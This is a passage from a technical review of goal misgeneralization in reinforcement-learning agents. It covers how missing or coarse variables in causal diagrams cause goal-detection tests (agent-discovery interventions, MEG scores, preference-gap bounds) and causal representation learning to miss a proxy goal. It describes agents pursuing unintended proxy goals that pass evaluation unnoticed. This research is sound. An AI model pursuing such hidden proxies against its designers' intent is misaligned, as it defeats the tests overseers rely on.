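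The example also shows how a coarse variable can produce a false arrow. Four-fifths of the first company's cheap plans are the good one, so 74% of claims under its cheap plans succeed. At the second company, only a fifth are the good one, and 26% succeed. In the true model, the company affects approval only through the choice of plan. But among customers with "cheap" plans, approval rates still differ greatly between the companies, so the analyst may conclude that the company influences approval directly.

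Xia and Bareinboim note that the condition is hard to verify without the true model and that methods for simplifying data will often violate it. They solve this by treating "give the customer a cheap plan" as a random draw from the cheap plans. This makes the intervention well defined, but the answer is then an average over the plans, weighted by their proportions in the draw.

### The color-versus-shape study

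Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that "color" was too coarse a description of what an agent had learned when it chose a yellow gem over a red line in a maze experiment. That choice had seemed to show that the agent had learned to follow color. They trained over 1,000 agents and tested them in more than 10 million episodes.

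They first found flaws in the original test. The agent saw a shrunken image of the maze, which erased the line about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. They therefore built a simpler version, with 5-by-5 mazes and no dead ends, and redrew the objects in pure colors. This also cut the computing time for one agent from about 40 hours to 40 minutes.

In the first experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line. The agents differed only in their random seed, the number that determined each network's starting weights and training levels. They then tested every agent on the same 1,000 new levels, each containing two objects. Because an agent on its way to one object sometimes steps on the other by accident, they counted reaching an object first 80% of the time as a full preference.

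With a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, as before. With a green line and a yellow gem, many preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. If the agents had learned only "yellow", the change from red to green should not have mattered.

The explanation lies in how a computer stores an image. Each pixel has three numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255. Pure yellow is (255, 255, 0), so a yellow line appears in both the red and the green channel. In a maze with a black background, an agent that finds the line through the green channel alone cannot detect a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem. A green line looks the same in that channel as the yellow line it trained on, so it goes to the line. An observer who had considered only color and shape would conclude that the agent follows color in one test and shape in the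 other.

To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed the patterned backgrounds, which were not equally strong in all three channels, and trained 100 new agents. The tests with red and green lines now gave much more similar results. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, the agents split about evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels. An agent's preference between these two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line.

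The channel explanation is good but incomplete. One agent preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may also have learned something about shape. Another result contradicts the simple version of the explanation. A red line on a black background appears only in the red channel, so agents trained to find it should have had to use that channel. A yellow line looks the same as a red line in the red channel, so these agents should have preferred the yellow line to a red gem. Instead, they split roughly evenly between the two, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain why.

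Because the seed affects which goal an agent learns, a given training procedure may not always teach the same goal. In the largest group, 512 agents learned to reach a white line, which appears in all three channels. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still moving through the maze competently, so an investigator who had trained only a few agents would probably have missed it.

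Newer work also suggests that agents' features do not always match the names researchers give them. Brown and Young report "feature confusion", in which training on one feature changes the value of another. In their fitted model, training on diamonds raised the value of circles, which no agent had seen in training, and lowered the value of rings. Removing these effects from the model raised its error on held-out training histories from 0.153 to 0.179. Perhaps the networks responded to a visual property that diamonds and circles share, but the experiment measured only choices and trained each agent with a single seed.

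The preference for shape in Brown and Young's mazes does not necessarily contradict the earlier preference for the yellow gem, because "color" meant a different variable in each experiment. Brown and Young's red, blue and green objects each used a single channel, so an agent could not learn half of a color, as it could with yellow.

### An invented example with the green channel

In an invented example of the same mechanism, an agent sees two objects and takes one. Its designers want it to take the yellow one, and their diagram has a node for each object that records only "yellow" or "not yellow". In training, the other object is always red. The trained policy takes whichever object has the higher green-channel value.

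| Object | Red, green, blue | Value in the diagram | Value that the policy compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark yellow | (180, 180, 0) | yellow | 180 |
| Red | (255, 0, 0) | not yellow | 0 |
| Cyan | (0, 255, 255) | not yellow | 255 |

Given a dark yellow object and a red one, the policy takes the yellow object, as its designers intended, but if the other object is cyan, it takes the cyan one. The two situations are identical in the diagram, so "make the other object not yellow" is an ambiguous intervention, and the policy's choice depends on whether the person carrying it out picks red or cyan.

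The green value also groups colors differently from the named variable. It separates red from cyan, which the diagram treats as the same, and it is 255 for both cyan and pure yellow, which the diagram distinguishes.

### Goals that depend on something outside the diagram

An agent has an outside goal if it responds to something the diagram does not describe even roughly. The imagined CoinRun agent that chases yellow things has an outside goal because the four-node diagram includes positions and rewards but not color.

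A missing variable of this kind can be harmless in training and matter only later. Suppose a modeler had drawn a diagram for Shah and colleagues' partner-following agent that included the spheres, their correct order and the agent's route, but no partner. In training, the expert partner visited the spheres in the correct order, so the variables in the diagram determined its route and the omission would have made no difference. When a later partner took a wrong order, those variables no longer determined its route, and the modeler could not have used the diagram to explain the agent's mistakes.

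Missing variables differ from latent variables, which are nodes in the diagram that someone cannot observe directly. Friedl and colleagues give Neptune as an example of a latent variable. Astronomers inferred its existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle observed it by telescope in 1846. Until someone proposed another planet, Neptune was a missing variable. The proposal made it a latent one, which astronomers could reason about and look for.

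Adding a node can also turn a goal outside the diagram into a combination of variables in it. In Langosco and colleagues' game of keys and chests, the screen showed collected keys in its top right corner. The agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach these pictures instead of opening the remaining chests, so it may have been pursuing anything that looked like a key. If the diagram includes only the keys still in the maze, that goal depends on something outside it. If the modeler adds a node for the number of keys collected, the diagram's variables determine where every picture of a key appears, so the goal becomes a combination of them.

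## What tests for goals report when a variable is missing

Researchers have proposed several ways to find an agent's goal by experiment instead of assuming it. Each needs a list of variables first, and none indicates when that list is incomplete.

### An intervention test for agents

Kenton and colleagues start from the idea that an agent would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water, but it would not adjust if the pipe were wider. A profit-maximizing firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

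The test gives each variable a second node, called its mechanism, which holds the rule that produces the variable's value. A decision's mechanism is the agent's policy. The investigator must be able to change each mechanism in a way the agent can learn about, for instance by keeping the change in place over many episodes.

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse's position X matches its choice with probability 0.75 and is the opposite square otherwise. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and in the left square otherwise, and the utility U is 1 if the mouse gets it. The mouse therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it chooses right, and 0.30 if it chooses left.

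The investigator changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed, and checks whether the policy changes. The mouse's policy responds to both the mechanism for the cheese's location and the mechanism for the ice. The mouse learns to go left if the cheese is in the right square 10% of the time instead of 90%, or if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

To find out which variable the mouse values for its own sake, the investigator cuts the arrows out of a variable and checks whether the mouse still adapts to changes in that variable's mechanism. If the mouse's position (X) no longer affects whether it gets the cheese (U), the mouse has no reason to adapt to the ice, so its position was only a means. U has no outgoing arrows to cut, and the mouse keeps adapting to changes in U's mechanism as long as its choice (D) has an effect. The algorithm therefore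 labels D as the decision, U as the utility and X as a chance node.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct causal influence diagram under five assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change of mechanism and that the investigator can impose any deterministic rule on any variable. They also take for granted that the list of variables includes the true decisions and utilities.

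When the relevant variables are in a hand-drawn diagram, the test can correct a mistake in how the diagram connects them. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding a content recommender for the clicks a user model predicts instead of actual clicks. Their diagram implied that the system would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the user model comes from. If developers fit it to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the model's predictions, which changes the recommender's policy. The test would detect that response. The diagram already had nodes for everything involved and lacked only a link between two of the rules that govern them.

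### Leaving out the utility

If the list omits the utility but includes its parents, the algorithm labels the parents as utilities. If the list omits a decision but includes the variables that the decision directly affects, the algorithm labels those variables as decisions.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a blueprint for a thermometer (B), the thermometer built from it (T), and whether its reading is correct (C). The designer would draw a different blueprint if people measured temperature on another scale, so when the model includes all three variables, the algorithm labels B as a decision and C as a utility. If the modeler leaves out C, T becomes the utility, and the designer appears to want a particular kind of thermometer for its own sake. If the modeler leaves out B instead, T becomes the decision.

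They consider all three descriptions reasonable, and that seems right for a thermometer, since anyone who wants correct readings also wants the right kind of instrument. The difference matters more for predicting behavior under new conditions. If the modeler of the icy squares leaves out U, the algorithm labels X as the utility, and the mouse appears to want to be in the right square. That description works while the cheese is usually there. When the cheese moves to the left, the mouse learns to go left, and no change in the model's variables explains why its policy changed.

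If the list also omits everything between the decision and the utility, the algorithm does not detect the agent. In the four-node CoinRun diagram, the only arrow out of the agent's action leads to the reward. If a modeler left out the reward, there would be no effects of the action to cut, so the algorithm would not label the action as a decision.

### Why the test is about training

A trained network with fixed weights usually doesn't count as an agent under this definition. Kenton and colleagues compare it to a thermostat. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold. If its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built a different thermostat. So the thermostat counts as an agent only when taken together with its design process. Similarly, the reinforcement learning process adapts to changes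 in the environment, but the policy it produces generally does not.

An investigator applying the test to CoinRun would have to change a rule, train a new agent, and compare its policy with the original agent's. Langosco and colleagues in effect did this when they moved the coin in 2% of the training levels.

For CoinRun, the test correctly labels the reward R as the utility, because training adapts to changes in R. This is true of the training process, but it doesn't show whether the policy trained on the original levels runs to the coin or to the end of the level. An investigator who took R to be the policy's own goal would overlook the misgeneralization, even though no variable was missing and the algorithm made no mistake.

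Another of the five assumptions requires the agent to always choose the same policy when several are equally good, so that a change of policy always has a cause in the environment. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents learned different preferences when trained with different random seeds. An investigator who retrained such agents could mistake the effect of a new seed for a response to the intervention. Fixing the seed would prevent this, but the result would then apply only to that seed.

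### Scoring a policy as it is

MacDermott and colleagues propose a measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), that does not require retraining. It also avoids an arbitrary choice in the intervention test, which is whether to include separate mechanism nodes in the diagram. They show that the same mouse can be modeled either way, and that Kenton's algorithm finds an agent only when the diagram includes these nodes.

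MEG measures how much better an investigator can predict a policy's actions by assuming that the policy optimizes some utility U than by guessing at random. To calculate it, the investigator needs the policy, either a utility function or a set of target variables, and the ability to run other policies in the same environment.

Since real agents make mistakes, the hypothesis has to cover different levels of competence. For every level of expected utility that some policy could achieve, MEG uses the most random policy that achieves it. For a single decision d in situation s, these policies have the form

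π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

With β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more reliably. If there are n possible actions, the score of the actual policy π is

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)]

The first logarithm increases with the probability the hypothesis gives to what the policy did, and the second is the value that guessing would give. For a series of decisions, the investigator adds the terms.

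MacDermott and colleagues describe a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and moves toward it 80% of the time. U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best prediction comes from β = log 2, which gives a probability of 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8 for moving toward the cheese. The average log-probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, and guessing gives log ½ = −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves toward the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

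A mouse that always *avoids* the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. The score toward anything the decision cannot affect is 0.

### Searching for an unknown utility

An investigator who doesn't know the agent's utility function can choose a set of target variables and take the highest score over all utility functions of those variables. If the only target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three functions to try, in which the mouse wants the cheese, wants to avoid it, or is indifferent.

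A test that searches over many utility functions can find a goal nobody specified. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent tries to reach a goal region without falling off a cliff. They enlarged the goal region from one square to four and calculated the optimal policy for each size. The score for the official reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies do well when the goal is easier. The score from searching over utility functions of the grid state stayed between 32 and 36, because the optimal policies kept heading for the nearest goal squares and so were described well by a narrower goal than the official one.

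That narrower goal was still a function of the agent's position, which was on the list. The search can also miss the best function. With one goal square, the search returned 34.3, less than the 37.8 for the official reward. MacDermott and colleagues warn that when the candidate utilities come from a neural network, as they did here, the result is only a lower limit.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" warns that a policy's maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) score depends heavily on which variables are chosen as targets. Every deterministic policy has the maximum score toward its own actions, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. Finding that a language model is highly goal-directed toward the text it outputs would therefore tell us little. A policy may also be strongly directed toward something nobody thought to measure, in which case its score toward the measured variables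 can be misleadingly low. The paper recommends treating MEG as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides, so a low score does not rule out a goal.

A high score can be misleading too. MEG depends on the situations the policy meets during measurement. In the original CoinRun levels, the coin is always at the end, so the scores for reaching the coin and reaching the end are equal. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring the score under interventions might separate real goals from spurious ones, but they leave this to future work.

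### MEG in the green-channel example

The invented agent takes whichever object has the higher green-channel value, so it takes a dark yellow object over a red one, but a cyan object over the yellow one. Its test results therefore depend heavily on the mix of situations. Let r be the share of episodes in which the other object is red.

An investigator who suspects that the agent wants yellow objects chooses as the target whether the object it takes is yellow. No utility function of that target distinguishes red from cyan, so each hypothesis gives the yellow object the same probability p in every episode. The average log-probability is r log p + (1 − r) log(1 − p), which is highest when p = r. Subtracting log ½ gives

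MEG toward yellow = r log r + (1 − r) log(1 − r) + log 2

For r = 0.9, this is 0.9 × (−0.105) + 0.1 × (−2.303) + 0.693 = 0.37.

If the target is the green value of the object taken, a utility that rises with that value is highest for the policy's actual choice in every episode. As β grows, the predicted probability of that choice approaches 1, and the score is log 2, or 0.69, regardless of the mix of rivals.

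| Share of red rivals | MEG toward yellow | MEG toward the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.69 |

The policy is the same in every row. When all the rivals are red, as they were in training, the score toward yellow is perfect and nothing suggests that a variable is missing. When 90% are red, the score falls to 0.37, the same as for an agent that wants yellow objects but picks the wrong one at random a tenth of the time. At 50%, the policy appears indifferent to yellow. At 10%, the score is 0.37 again, but the best hypothesis is that the agent avoids yellow.

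### When measured variables reveal an unmeasured goal

MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem that offers some protection when the true goal is not among the measured variables. Let T be an unmeasured goal and S a set of measured variables. If the decision and T are independent once S is known, the score toward S is at least as high as the score toward T.

The proof converts any utility function of T into a utility function of S:

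U_S(s) = Σ_t P(T = t | S = s) · U_T(t)

Given S, T does not depend on the policy, so the probabilities in this sum are the same for all policies. Every policy therefore has the same expected utility under U_S as under U_T, and the two functions make the same predictions about behavior. A search over utility functions of S includes every such U_S, so it cannot do worse than a search over utility functions of T. In the paper's example, an agent that is goal-directed toward next week must also be goal-directed toward tomorrow.

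However, the condition is easy to violate. Suppose the mouse always moves toward the cheese, but the investigator records only the square where it ends up, which is on the left half the time and on the right half the time. The mouse's score toward its final position is then 0. The theorem doesn't apply, because the location of the cheese affects both the mouse's choice and whether it eats. If the investigator adds the cheese's location to the targets, the score rises to 0.69, even with no record of whether the mouse ate anything. MacDermott and colleagues make a similar point about agents that follow instructions, whose goal-directedness is fully measured only if the targets include the instruction.

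In the color example, recording all three color channels of the object the agent takes would satisfy the condition, and the score would be 0.69 even if nobody had thought of the green channel as a goal. Recording only "yellow" or "not yellow" is not enough, because objects that are not yellow differ in their green values.

Detailed targets bring back the problem of trivial fit, though. With only three colors of object, and dark yellow always one of the pair, any fixed rule for choosing between the colors fits some utility function of the channel values. A score of 0.69 would then show only that the policy chooses by color. A high score would mean more with dozens of colors in many pairs, because the policy would have to choose consistently to get one.

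### Predicting decisions from past behavior

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives a range of possibilities instead of a label or a score. An observer has data on what follows each of an agent's decisions in one environment and wants to predict which decision the agent would prefer after an intervention.

These tests assume that the agent acts as if it had a causal model and chose the decision with the highest expected utility in that model. They also assume that the model gives the right probabilities for what follows each decision in the original environment. Many causal models meet this second requirement but predict different effects for interventions.

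The *preference gap* between decisions d and d* is the difference between their expected utilities after the intervention, according to the agent's model:

Δ = E[U | d] − E[U | d*]

Utility runs from 0 to 1, so the gap lies between −1 and 1. The observer looks for the smallest gap among all models that fit the data. If that gap is positive, the agent will not choose d*.

In the paper's example, a medical AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1, and its utility Y is 1 if the patient does well. Z, a yes-or-no measure of blood pressure, is 1 for 40% of patients. In the data, all of these patients do well on treatment 1, but half (20% of all patients) do well on treatment 0. The question is which treatment the system would prefer for patients who also take a drug that fixes Z at 1.

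The data don't show how the other 60% of patients would respond with Z at 1. In the worst case for treatment 1, the system believes all of them would do badly on it and well on treatment 0. Treatment 1's advantage is then 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4. In the worst case for treatment 0, its advantage is 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8. Neither worst-case advantage is positive, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

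Bellot and colleagues show that both preferences are possible by constructing two models that match the data exactly. In one model, after the intervention, treatment 1 succeeds in 80% of cases and treatment 0 in 20%. In the other, treatment 1 succeeds in 40% of cases and treatment 0 in 80%.

The method gives firmer answers when the new conditions were already common in the data. Suppose Z had been 1 for 90% of patients, and all of these patients did well on treatment 1 while none did well on treatment 0. The smallest gap in favor of treatment 1 would be 0.9 − (0 + 0.1) = 0.8, so the observer could be sure that the system would not choose treatment 0.

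### Bounds for a hidden proxy

These calculations require the observer to know the agent's utility. Bellot and colleagues then suppose that the system has learned its own concept of health, Y\*, which the observer cannot see. They assume only that when Y is 1, Y\* is also 1 with probability at least α, whatever the treatment and blood pressure. The smallest gap in favor of treatment 1 becomes α × 0.4 − 1, and the smallest in favor of treatment 0 becomes α × 0.2 − 1.

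| What the observer assumes about the utility | Smallest gap in favor of treatment 1 | Smallest gap in favor of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| It is Y | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| It is a proxy with α = 0.9 | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| It is a proxy with α = 0 | −1 | −1 |

A smallest gap of −1 means that the data tell the observer nothing.

Bellot and colleagues conclude correctly that some prediction is possible in principle even when the agent pursues a proxy, but their assumption is too weak to rule out any decision. The formula subtracts 1 from a number that is at most 1, so the result can never be positive. This is because α limits how often the proxy fails when the patient does well, but not how often it succeeds when the patient does badly. The system might count every bad outcome of treatment 0 as a success, which is why the first number would fall from −0.4 to −0.6 even at α = 1.

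A second assumption, that Y\* is 1 for at most 10% of patients who do badly, would let the observer again rule out treatment 0 in the case where 90% of patients had Z at 1. With α = 0.9, the smallest gap in favor of treatment 1 would be 0.81 − (0.09 + 0.1) = 0.62.

Both assumptions are about how the known utility relates to the unknown one. If the proxy depends on a missing variable, the observer has no data for estimating that relationship and must use α = 0, unless there is some other reason to assume a close match.

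The observer may also be uncertain about the intervention. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns that the rule for some variable has changed, and the observer doesn't know how, the smallest gap is −1 for every pair of decisions, whatever the data. A change in a missing variable can put an observer in this position, because it appears as an unexplained change in the rule for some named variable. Partial information narrows the range. If the observer knows that Z is 1 for 90% of a new, older group of patients, the two limits are −0.55 and −1.

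### Ambiguous interventions

All three methods assume that setting a variable to a value has one definite effect. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, examine what happens if it doesn't. They use a simplified version of the cholesterol case with invented probabilities. HDL and LDL can each be low or high, and total cholesterol is medium when exactly one of them is high.

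| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.4 |
| high | low | medium | 0.1 |
| low | high | medium | 0.8 |
| high | high | high | 0.3 |

Either of the two middle rows satisfies the instruction "set total cholesterol to medium". In their population, 20% of people have high HDL and, independently, 40% have high LDL, so the overall rate of heart disease is about 48%. Following the instruction could therefore cut the risk to 10% or raise it to 80%.

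A randomized trial would not expose the problem. If every doctor in the trial used a drug that raised LDL and lowered HDL, the researchers would measure a risk of 80% and see nothing in the data to suggest that another drug could produce 10%. Spirtes and Scheines say that one can report the whole range, average over the possibilities using prior probabilities, or answer "can't tell". They call it misleading to report one possible result as if it were the only one.

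Whether an intervention is ambiguous depends on the effect of interest. In a second version of the example, the probability of heart disease is 0.3 whenever total cholesterol is medium, whichever component is high. But HDL also causes another disease, with probability 0.9 when it is high and 0.2 when it is low, so setting total cholesterol to medium still has an ambiguous effect on that disease. An algorithm that assumes unambiguous interventions would conclude from the data that total cholesterol has no effect on that disease, while an algorithm without the assumption would answer "can't tell".

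According to Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, conflicting results from different studies are a possible symptom of a missing variable. They don't prove that one is missing, since studies can also disagree because an intervention affected the outcome by some route other than the variable under study. Dong also explains that the usual statistical remedy for misleading correlations, holding other causes fixed, doesn't work here, because changing total cholesterol while holding LDL fixed means changing HDL.

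### Two ways to make an object "not yellow"

The same thing happens in the color example. Suppose two investigators make the rival "not yellow", one by painting it red and the other by painting it cyan. They will report opposite results, although the designers' diagram treats both changes as the same intervention.

The diagram also leaves out the change that would explain the disagreement. Spirtes notes in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* that whether an action counts as manipulating a variable depends on which other variables are in the model. Repainting a red rival cyan reverses the policy's choice, but the rival is "not yellow" before and after, so the repainting is not an intervention on any variable in this diagram.

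Kenton and colleagues advise modelers to use a variable only when it is fully clear how to measure and set it, and "not yellow" fails that standard. Training with red rivals can produce a policy that follows the green channel. That policy would always choose wrongly if the rivals were cyan, so retraining with cyan rivals would produce a different one. Whether the policy appears to respond to the intervention therefore depends on the rivals' paint. In MEG, the mix of paints is the share r, which no variable in the diagram represents.

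The medical bounds depend on a similar assumption. The limit of −0.4 relies on the outcomes of the 40% of patients who already had Z at 1 as a guide to what would happen when a drug sets Z to 1. If one drug produces the same blood pressure in a way that also affects the disease, those outcomes are no longer a guide, and the limit falls to −1.

### Variation that the named variables do not explain

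An investigator can check for a missing variable without guessing what it is. The investigator collects observations in which all the named variables have the same values, shows each one to the frozen policy many times, and compares how often the policy takes each action. If the frequencies differ reliably between observations, the policy is responding to something that the named variables do not determine.

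Showing agents the same screens repeatedly can separate two agents that MEG cannot. When the rival object is red on 90% of screens, the green-channel policy and the clumsy yellow-seeker both take the yellow object 90% of the time, and both have a MEG score of 0.37 toward yellow. Over repeated showings, the clumsy agent takes the yellow object about 90% of the time on every screen, while the green-channel policy always takes it on screens with a red rival and never on screens with a cyan one.

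The investigator must also hold fixed whatever else the policy can use, including the objects' positions and, for a policy with memory, what it saw earlier. The check finds nothing if every rival in the collection is red. It also misses combined goals such as A xor B, which can't vary once A and B are both fixed.

Leftover variation does not by itself show that the policy has another goal. When two routes to the same object are equally good, a network may choose between them based on a background detail. The policy's behavior would then depend on that detail even if it had no other goal.

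The missing variable may also affect the agent's skill. In the original color-and-shape maze test, shrinking the image erased the line about half the time. An agent that wanted the line would have behaved differently when it could see the line than when it couldn't. If the diagram recorded only which objects were in the maze, this difference would count as unexplained variation, even though the agent's goal stayed the same.

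An agent can also use a feature as a clue to something else. When Shah and colleagues' agent changed its route to match its partner's, it might have been using the partner to work out the correct order of the spheres, or just following it. The researchers could test this with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, but only because they knew about the partner and could control what it did.

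## Learning variables from data with causal representation learning

Unexplained variation in a policy's choices can show that a diagram lacks a variable, but not which one. Causal representation learning is a family of methods for inferring variables, and the arrows between them, from raw data such as images. If these methods worked on an agent's environment, a modeler would not have to think of every variable in advance.

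The usual setup has latent variables z = (z1, …, zn) and a function g that turns them into observations:

x = g(z)

In CoinRun, z might contain the positions of the character, the coin and the end wall, and x would be the pixels on the screen. Researchers call g the mixing function because one pixel can depend on several latents. The learner must infer z from many samples of x, without being given g.

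Learning z from data is possible only if z is identifiable, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions determine z up to harmless changes such as relabeling. Otherwise, two researchers with unlimited data could recover different variables, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

### Why passive observation is not enough

Suppose z1 and z2 are independent, each with a standard normal distribution, and g is linear, so that x = Gz for some matrix G. Take any rotation R and define new latents and a new matrix:

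z′ = Rz and G′ = GR⁻¹

Then G′z′ = GR⁻¹Rz = Gz = x, so the new latents produce exactly the same observations. They are also independent standard normals, because a cloud of points drawn from z is circular and looks the same from every angle. A rotation of 45 degrees gives

z1′ = (z1 + z2)/√2 and z2′ = (z2 − z1)/√2

If z1 is an object's height on the screen and z2 is its horizontal position, the learner could equally well output two diagonal coordinates. An agent that goes straight up would then appear to pursue a combination of two variables.

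The rotation argument depends on the normal distribution. With other distributions, rotating the latents generally makes them dependent, and independent component analysis uses this to find the original axes. But it assumes the latents are independent, and variables connected by arrows usually are not. It also fails in general when g can be any nonlinear function.

Arrows add a further ambiguity. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, show that passive data from a linear model always fit another model whose latents have no arrows between them. In their example, z2 influences z1:

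z2 = ε2 and z1 = −z2 + ε1

x1 = −2z1 + 2z2 and x2 = 2z1 − z2

The noise terms ε1 and ε2 are independent and have variance 1. Substituting them for the latents gives

x1 = −2ε1 + 4ε2 and x2 = 2ε1 − 3ε2

A learner could therefore take ε1 and ε2 as the latents, draw no arrow between them, and fit the data perfectly. An intervention on z2 that cuts the variance of ε2 to 1/4 doesn't distinguish this model from the one with an arrow, because both predict the same variances (8 and 6.25) and the same covariance (−7).

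An intervention on z1 does distinguish them. If z1 no longer depends on z2 and becomes independent noise with variance 1, the variances of x1 and x2 become 8 and 5, and their covariance becomes −6. In the model without arrows, changing the variance of one latent cannot produce these numbers.

### When two latents coincide in training

Goal misgeneralization involves a worse problem than rotation. In the original CoinRun levels, the coin's position always equals the position of the level's end. Suppose some measurement depends on both:

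x = a1·z1 + a2·z2

If z1 = z2 = z in every training level, then x = (a1 + a2)z, so the data determine only the sum of the weights. Weights of 3 and 1 fit as well as weights of 0 and 4, however many training levels there are. Once the coin moves, the two pairs give different values of x. With z1 = 5 and z2 = 9, the first pair gives 24 and the second gives 36.

Extra measurements don't help either, since each reveals only its own sum. In the linear setting, Squires and colleagues' method counts the latents by the rank of the data's covariance matrix, which is the number of independent directions in which the data vary. Two latents that always coincide add only one direction, so the count would come out one too low, with no warning. (Their assumptions exclude this case by giving each latent its own noise.)

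A person looking at a CoinRun screen sees a coin and a wall, but already knows that coins can be moved. A learner that has seen only the training levels has no evidence that the coin and the wall are separate objects.

This is a serious limit for studying proxy goals, because an investigator cannot identify the proxy's feature and the intended one as two latents using only training levels where they always vary together. The investigator needs data in which one feature changes without the other, so a person or some other process has to vary them separately.

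### What interventions add

Squires and colleagues prove that interventions can restore identifiability when the latent model and the mixing function are both linear. There must be at least as many observed variables as latents, and different latents must have distinguishable effects on the observations. The learner needs passive data and data from one perfect intervention on each latent, which cuts all the arrows into that latent but may leave it random. Once a convention sets each latent's scale, these data determine the latents, the arrows and the mixing matrix up to relabelings that respect the order of the arrows.

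In the worst case, leaving out even one of these interventions makes the model unidentifiable. Soft interventions, which change how a latent variable depends on its causes without removing that dependence, generally reveal only which latents are upstream of which.

The method doesn't require labels for which latent each intervention changed. It compares the inverse covariance matrix before and after each intervention. If none of the other latents cause the altered one, the difference between the two matrices has rank 1, and otherwise it has rank 2. A rank above 2 suggests that the intervention changed several latents at once, so the data provide a partial check on the assumption that each intervention changes only one.

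When there are more latent variables than observed ones, covariances are no longer enough to identify the linear causal model. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) proves that one perfect intervention per latent variable can still identify it, but only with higher-order cumulants, which are uninformative when the noise is Gaussian.

Images are rarely linear functions of the variables of interest. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) allows the causal rules and the mixing function to have almost any smooth form. With more than two latent variables, it requires two different perfect interventions on each. The learner must know which pairs of datasets come from interventions on the same variable, but doesn't need to know which variable that is.

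The reason for the pairs is that everything else cancels. Suppose two datasets differ only in the rule for z1, which is normal with variance 1 in both but has mean 0 in one and mean 1 in the other. For any image x, compare how probable it is in each dataset. The mixing function and the rules for all the other latents contribute the same factors to both probabilities, so the ratio depends only on z1:

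log [p₁(x)/p₀(x)] = z1 − 1/2

A learner that can estimate this ratio can recover z1 from the image, up to a shift, without knowing beforehand that z1 exists. If the second dataset had also changed the rule for z2, the ratio would have depended on both variables.

The theorem has several other conditions:

- The mixing function is deterministic, smooth and invertible, so an image determines all the latents.
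- The learner knows the number of latents.
- The distribution satisfies faithfulness, so it contains no exact cancellations.
- Every combination of latent values has positive probability density.
- The two rules in each pair differ everywhere, in the sense that the ratio of their densities always rises or always falls.

The requirement that every combination be possible rules out latents that always coincide, so the theorem doesn't apply to the original CoinRun levels.

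When the conditions hold, the learner recovers the latents up to relabeling and a separate invertible rescaling of each one. Von Kügelgen and colleagues show that interventional data cannot remove this ambiguity. Because the units are unknown, the learned model can't predict exactly what an intervention will do, but it preserves the strength of each causal influence. The ambiguity is fairly harmless for describing goals. "Prefers high z1" might become "prefers low z1′", but the goal still depends on the same single variable.

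Requiring the modeler to know the number of hidden variables is awkward when the modeler may have missed one. *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions* (Jiang and Aragam, 2023) assumes neither that this number is known nor that faithfulness holds. It gives conditions under which at most one unknown intervention per hidden variable is enough to reconstruct the graph over the hidden variables.

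Interventions with unknown targets may help with the problem of missing variables, because an investigator could benefit from a change without knowing what it affects. For example, if a new version of a game altered the lighting, a learner could recover lighting as a latent variable. But the theorems still assume a separate change, or pair of changes, for each latent variable, so the modeler still partly chooses the variables by choosing what to vary.

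### Known actions over time

Many trained agents act on their environments, and their logs record those actions. In *CITRIS*, Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues (2022) use image sequences and tell the learner which latents an intervention changed at each step, but not their new values. They assume that each latent depends only on the previous time step, that the rules don't change over time, and that both the latents and any image noise can be recovered from the image.

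They prove that if two latents are only ever changed together, or never changed, then in some environments no method can separate them using such data. Their example is a ball whose two coordinates follow Gaussian distributions, where the rotation problem recurs.

CITRIS also recovers only the part of a latent variable that the interventions affect. In another example, a ball moves freely within one of two boxes, and an intervention moves it to the same relative position in the other box. The method recovers the box as a variable and puts the position within the box into a leftover group. So the variables it recovers depend on the interventions in the data.

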